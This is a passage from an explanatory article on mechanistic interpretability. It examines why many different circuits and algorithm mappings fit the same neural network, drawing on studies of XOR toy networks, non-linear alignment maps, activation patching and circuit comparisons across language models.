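Their first example was a network trained to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three units. They ran every possible circuit as if it were a complete network, and 85 of them gave the right answer every time. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the unit's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

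Starting from the algorithm gave fewer explanations, but still many. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map their steps onto the network with perfect interchange accuracy, not counting mappings contained in larger ones. Both algorithms had perfect mappings. Most of the explanations from the two approaches were incompatible, because they proposed different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

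The tests did exclude many candidates. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues listed 56 logical formulas that compute XOR, and only four had a perfect mapping.

They then trained many networks with different random starting weights. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm approach. These figures leave out networks for which they found no explanation. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped the larger circuits to keep the calculation manageable.

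Training a network on more logic gates at once, from one up to four, reduced the number of explanations. Adding gates beyond four made no clear difference.

Finally, they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and examined only its last part, which had three layers of three units and one output. This part alone had 3,209 valid circuits. If the rest of the network has any valid circuit, each of the 3,209 can complete it, so the whole network has at least that many.

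### Why so many explanations fit

Some of the variety arises because ordinary inputs never produce certain combinations of activations. In the XOR example above, OR is never false while AND is true, so the network's ordinary activations fit either rule for combining them. Méloux and colleagues required circuit interpretations to match only ordinary activations, which helps explain why they counted so many more interpretations than mappings that passed the interchange tests.

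A unit can also take more than two values, and the researcher must choose where to divide them into true and false. Our unit h₁ takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A threshold between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, while a threshold between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. The second reading fails in our network because h₁ and h₂ would then both represent AND, which is not enough to explain the output. In a larger network, other units may supply the missing information. Méloux and colleagues list a unit that could be read in two such ways, with 12 complete interpretations for each reading.

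A network has more possible circuits when some of its parts don't affect its answers. If ten connections make no difference to the answers in any combination, a circuit can include or omit each of them, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 circuits. A wider network has room for more such parts, though extra tasks may use some of them.

The toy networks may exaggerate the problem. An explanation of a network that computes XOR has to fit only four possible inputs, whereas an explanation of a language model has to fit a huge variety of texts. But language models also have far more components that could be redundant. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to such models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scale should show why. Their digit classifier is only weak evidence that the problem persists at larger scale, because they counted circuits in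 a very small part of the network and the task had only two possible answers.

### Aligning almost any algorithm with a network

In large networks, a step of an algorithm may correspond to a pattern across many units rather than a single unit. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into new variables and can convert them back. They overwrite one of these variables, convert back to activations and run the rest of the network. A common method trains the map to make the interchange interventions succeed.

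Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction any algorithm that solves a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that solves it, under these conditions:

- the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all finite texts can
- every layer gives different activations for different inputs
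- in every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output
- the network has enough units and layers to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order
- the network solves the task.

The proof allows the map to be as complicated as necessary. If a layer's activations identify the input, the map can use them to work out what the algorithm would do. It can then choose activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer, provided that every output can be produced by some activations. The alignment therefore shows what the map can compute, whether or not the network computes it. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

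Their experiments included networks that could not do the task, a case the theorem does not cover. They used language models with 31 to 410 million weights and sentences like the one about Anna and Ben. The algorithm first determined the order of the names and then chose the answer. With a non-linear map, it aligned perfectly even with untrained models of every size. Those models had random weights and had not learned the task, so the map must have supplied the algorithm.

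This alignment broke down when the test sentences contained names that were not in the map's training data. Testing alignment on new kinds of input can therefore expose some false explanations. Linear maps also gave a more plausible result, since their accuracy approached 100 per cent only in the fully trained model and roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps for this reason, and other studies have found that networks store some information nonlinearly.

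The restriction to linear maps thus acts like regularisation in aquifer calibration. It excludes many explanations that fit the tests, but the remaining ones are only as reliable as the assumption behind the restriction.

### Interventions compared with pumping tests

Overwriting an activation, like pumping a well, can separate explanations that agree under ordinary conditions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example of explanations that agree. Two units, A and B, each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A, only B, or both reproduces every output. The two single-unit circuits are the same size, so choosing the smallest circuit does not decide between them.

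When B is forced to be 1 while X is 0, the full network returns 1, but the circuit containing only A returns 0. If a quarter of the tests force B to be 1, and X is 0 in half of those, this circuit is wrong in at least 12.5 per cent of all tests. Forcing A to be 1 rules out the circuit containing only B in the same way, so only the circuit with both units remains.

Hydraulic tomography also uses a series of interventions to rule out properties that fit the natural flow. But a hydrogeologist can pump only where there are wells, and the effect of a small feature fades with distance. A developer can set any activation in a network to any value and record the result without measurement error.

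Pumping an aquifer gives hydrogeologists new data about properties they do not know. When a developer intervenes on a network whose weights are known, the

 weights already determine the result, so the developer learns nothing new about them but can check whether a simpler explanation predicts the same result. Nobody can run every such test on a large network, since even 100 units have about 10³⁰ subsets to overwrite.

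Overwriting an activation can also put the network into a state that no real input would produce. *Position* (2026) lists, among the unstated assumptions of interpretability research, the assumption that patching does not activate normally dormant circuits. For example, we rejected the rival XOR algorithm because of a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use, so the test measured how the network responds to that combination but not how it answers any ordinary input.

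The choice of replacement value can also change the conclusion. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on the neurons' signal, but there was no evidence that it carried information about a particular city. The zeroing result alone would normally suggest that the neurons help the model find the capital.

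### Different circuits for the same task

Yavuz also tested questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower. In each of three small language models, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with their activations from a question about the first step alone. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as France, in 28 of 32 cases. Overwriting random neurons never had this effect.

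Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. The smallest subset that changed the model's preference had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference. This was more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, although Yavuz chose the cutoff between low and high confidence after seeing some of the results.

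*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a network has several circuits that overlap little and all reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of the network that some must add up to nearly the same result. For example, there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 components out of 100. The small differences between those results don't change the network's top answer if it leads by a clear margin.

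Such circuits could still be different samples of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which a model is given a sequence such as A B C D, is later given A B C again, and should continue with D. They drew one set of words from each of four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and added a fifth set that mixed the bands. They ran three searches for each set on each of five language models, which produced 75 circuits.

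Much of the variation between circuits came from the search itself. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37 per cent of the connections that appeared in either one, compared with 39 per cent for two circuits from the same band.

The differences mattered little for performance. Connections found for only one band improved accuracy on the other sets 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own set. In all but the smallest model, the connections found for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy. When the researchers swapped activations between inputs from different bands, the output in the same four models followed the swapped activations at least 94 per cent of the time, about as often as with swaps within a band.

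Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their method could detect separate mechanisms by training small networks to follow two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. They first confirmed in six networks that the rules relied on different components. In those networks, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

This is good evidence that the copying circuits do the same job, but it doesn't fully establish that there is only one mechanism. The models could contain several parallel pathways for that job, and the researchers say their results neither prove nor exclude this. They also treated each attention head as a single component, so they could have missed differences inside it.

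More generally, the explanation depends on the choice of component. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that circuits made of large components were similar across inputs but also across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between inputs.

### Several mechanisms for one task

A single task can also involve several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first showed that a search can merge two mechanisms without any sign of it in the usual score. This score measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's preference for the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than a model with the whole circuit disabled.

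One task was addition and the other was recalling which object was in which box. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A search on an equal mixture of the two tasks produced one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Almost all of its connections were also in one or both of the separate circuits. A researcher who treated the mixture as one task would have had no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

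Rai and colleagues then created variants of four tasks by changing details such as the number of people in a sentence or the position of the object in a list. In three language models, they compared 136 pairs of variants by testing each variant's circuit on the other. Both circuits worked in 43 pairs, only one worked in 86, and neither worked in 7.

The seven failures are the strongest evidence that a model handles variants of one task differently. The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may only partly overlap. In the box task, a circuit found using questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

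These results are compatible with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who changed how common the words were but kept the form of the copying task. Rai and colleagues mostly changed the form of the problem, which is more likely to require different steps. Their own copying task, which varied the length of the repeated sequence, showed no failures in any model. Both groups found that researchers need to test each circuit on the other's inputs, because comparing connections is not enough. Such tests sometimes show that different circuits are not interchangeable, as in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which studied how researchers' choices of method affect the circuits they find.

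### Comparing networks without describing their algorithms

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They make variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then compare hidden activations, treating two networks as similar if a linear transformation can convert one's activations into the other's.

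If the networks use the same algorithm, a variant of the first should be no more similar to the first network than the second network is. In each of n rounds, the test checks this once for each network and adds a point whenever the variant is at least as similar as the other network. With s points in total, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|

The score is 1 if the variants do better half the time (s/n = 1) and 0 if they always do better (s/n = 2).

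Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that were each built to use one of six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

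They also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences like the one about Anna and Ben. Earlier studies had found that the two families used different circuits for this task. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If a small model uses the same algorithm as a large one, researchers could study the small one instead.

The test does not require choosing between descriptions of an algorithm, but it still requires a circuit to determine which parts to alter, and different searches may return different circuits. It also assumes that networks with the same algorithm have linearly related activations. Braun and colleagues' results on linear networks are a reason to be cautious about such comparisons.

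### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Some researchers reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts what a network will do and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues discuss an earlier dispute over a popular method, which one group warned might activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. The method's defenders answered in part that its explanations still let people predict and change the model's behaviour. Physicists likewise use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

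This reply works for questions to which all the acceptable explanations give the same answer. Any perfect circuit can predict the outputs it was tested on. Auditors of models with planted behaviours also did not need to find a unique mechanism, because they succeeded by naming the behaviour.

A circuit that explains every output correctly may still not show a developer how to remove a behaviour. In the example with two copies of X, a developer who accepted the circuit containing only A might switch A off and expect the output to stay at 0, but the output would not change because B would still pass on the input. Language models can have similar backups, and some attention heads take over when researchers disable others.

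Stricter criteria can reduce the number of explanations. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, and requiring evidence that the parts it leaves out have no effect. The second requirement would have exposed the mistake about A, because forcing B to be 1 changes the output.

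According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers who have not ruled out alternative explanations of a behaviour can say that changing a circuit has a certain effect on the model, but should not say that the circuit is the only explanation.
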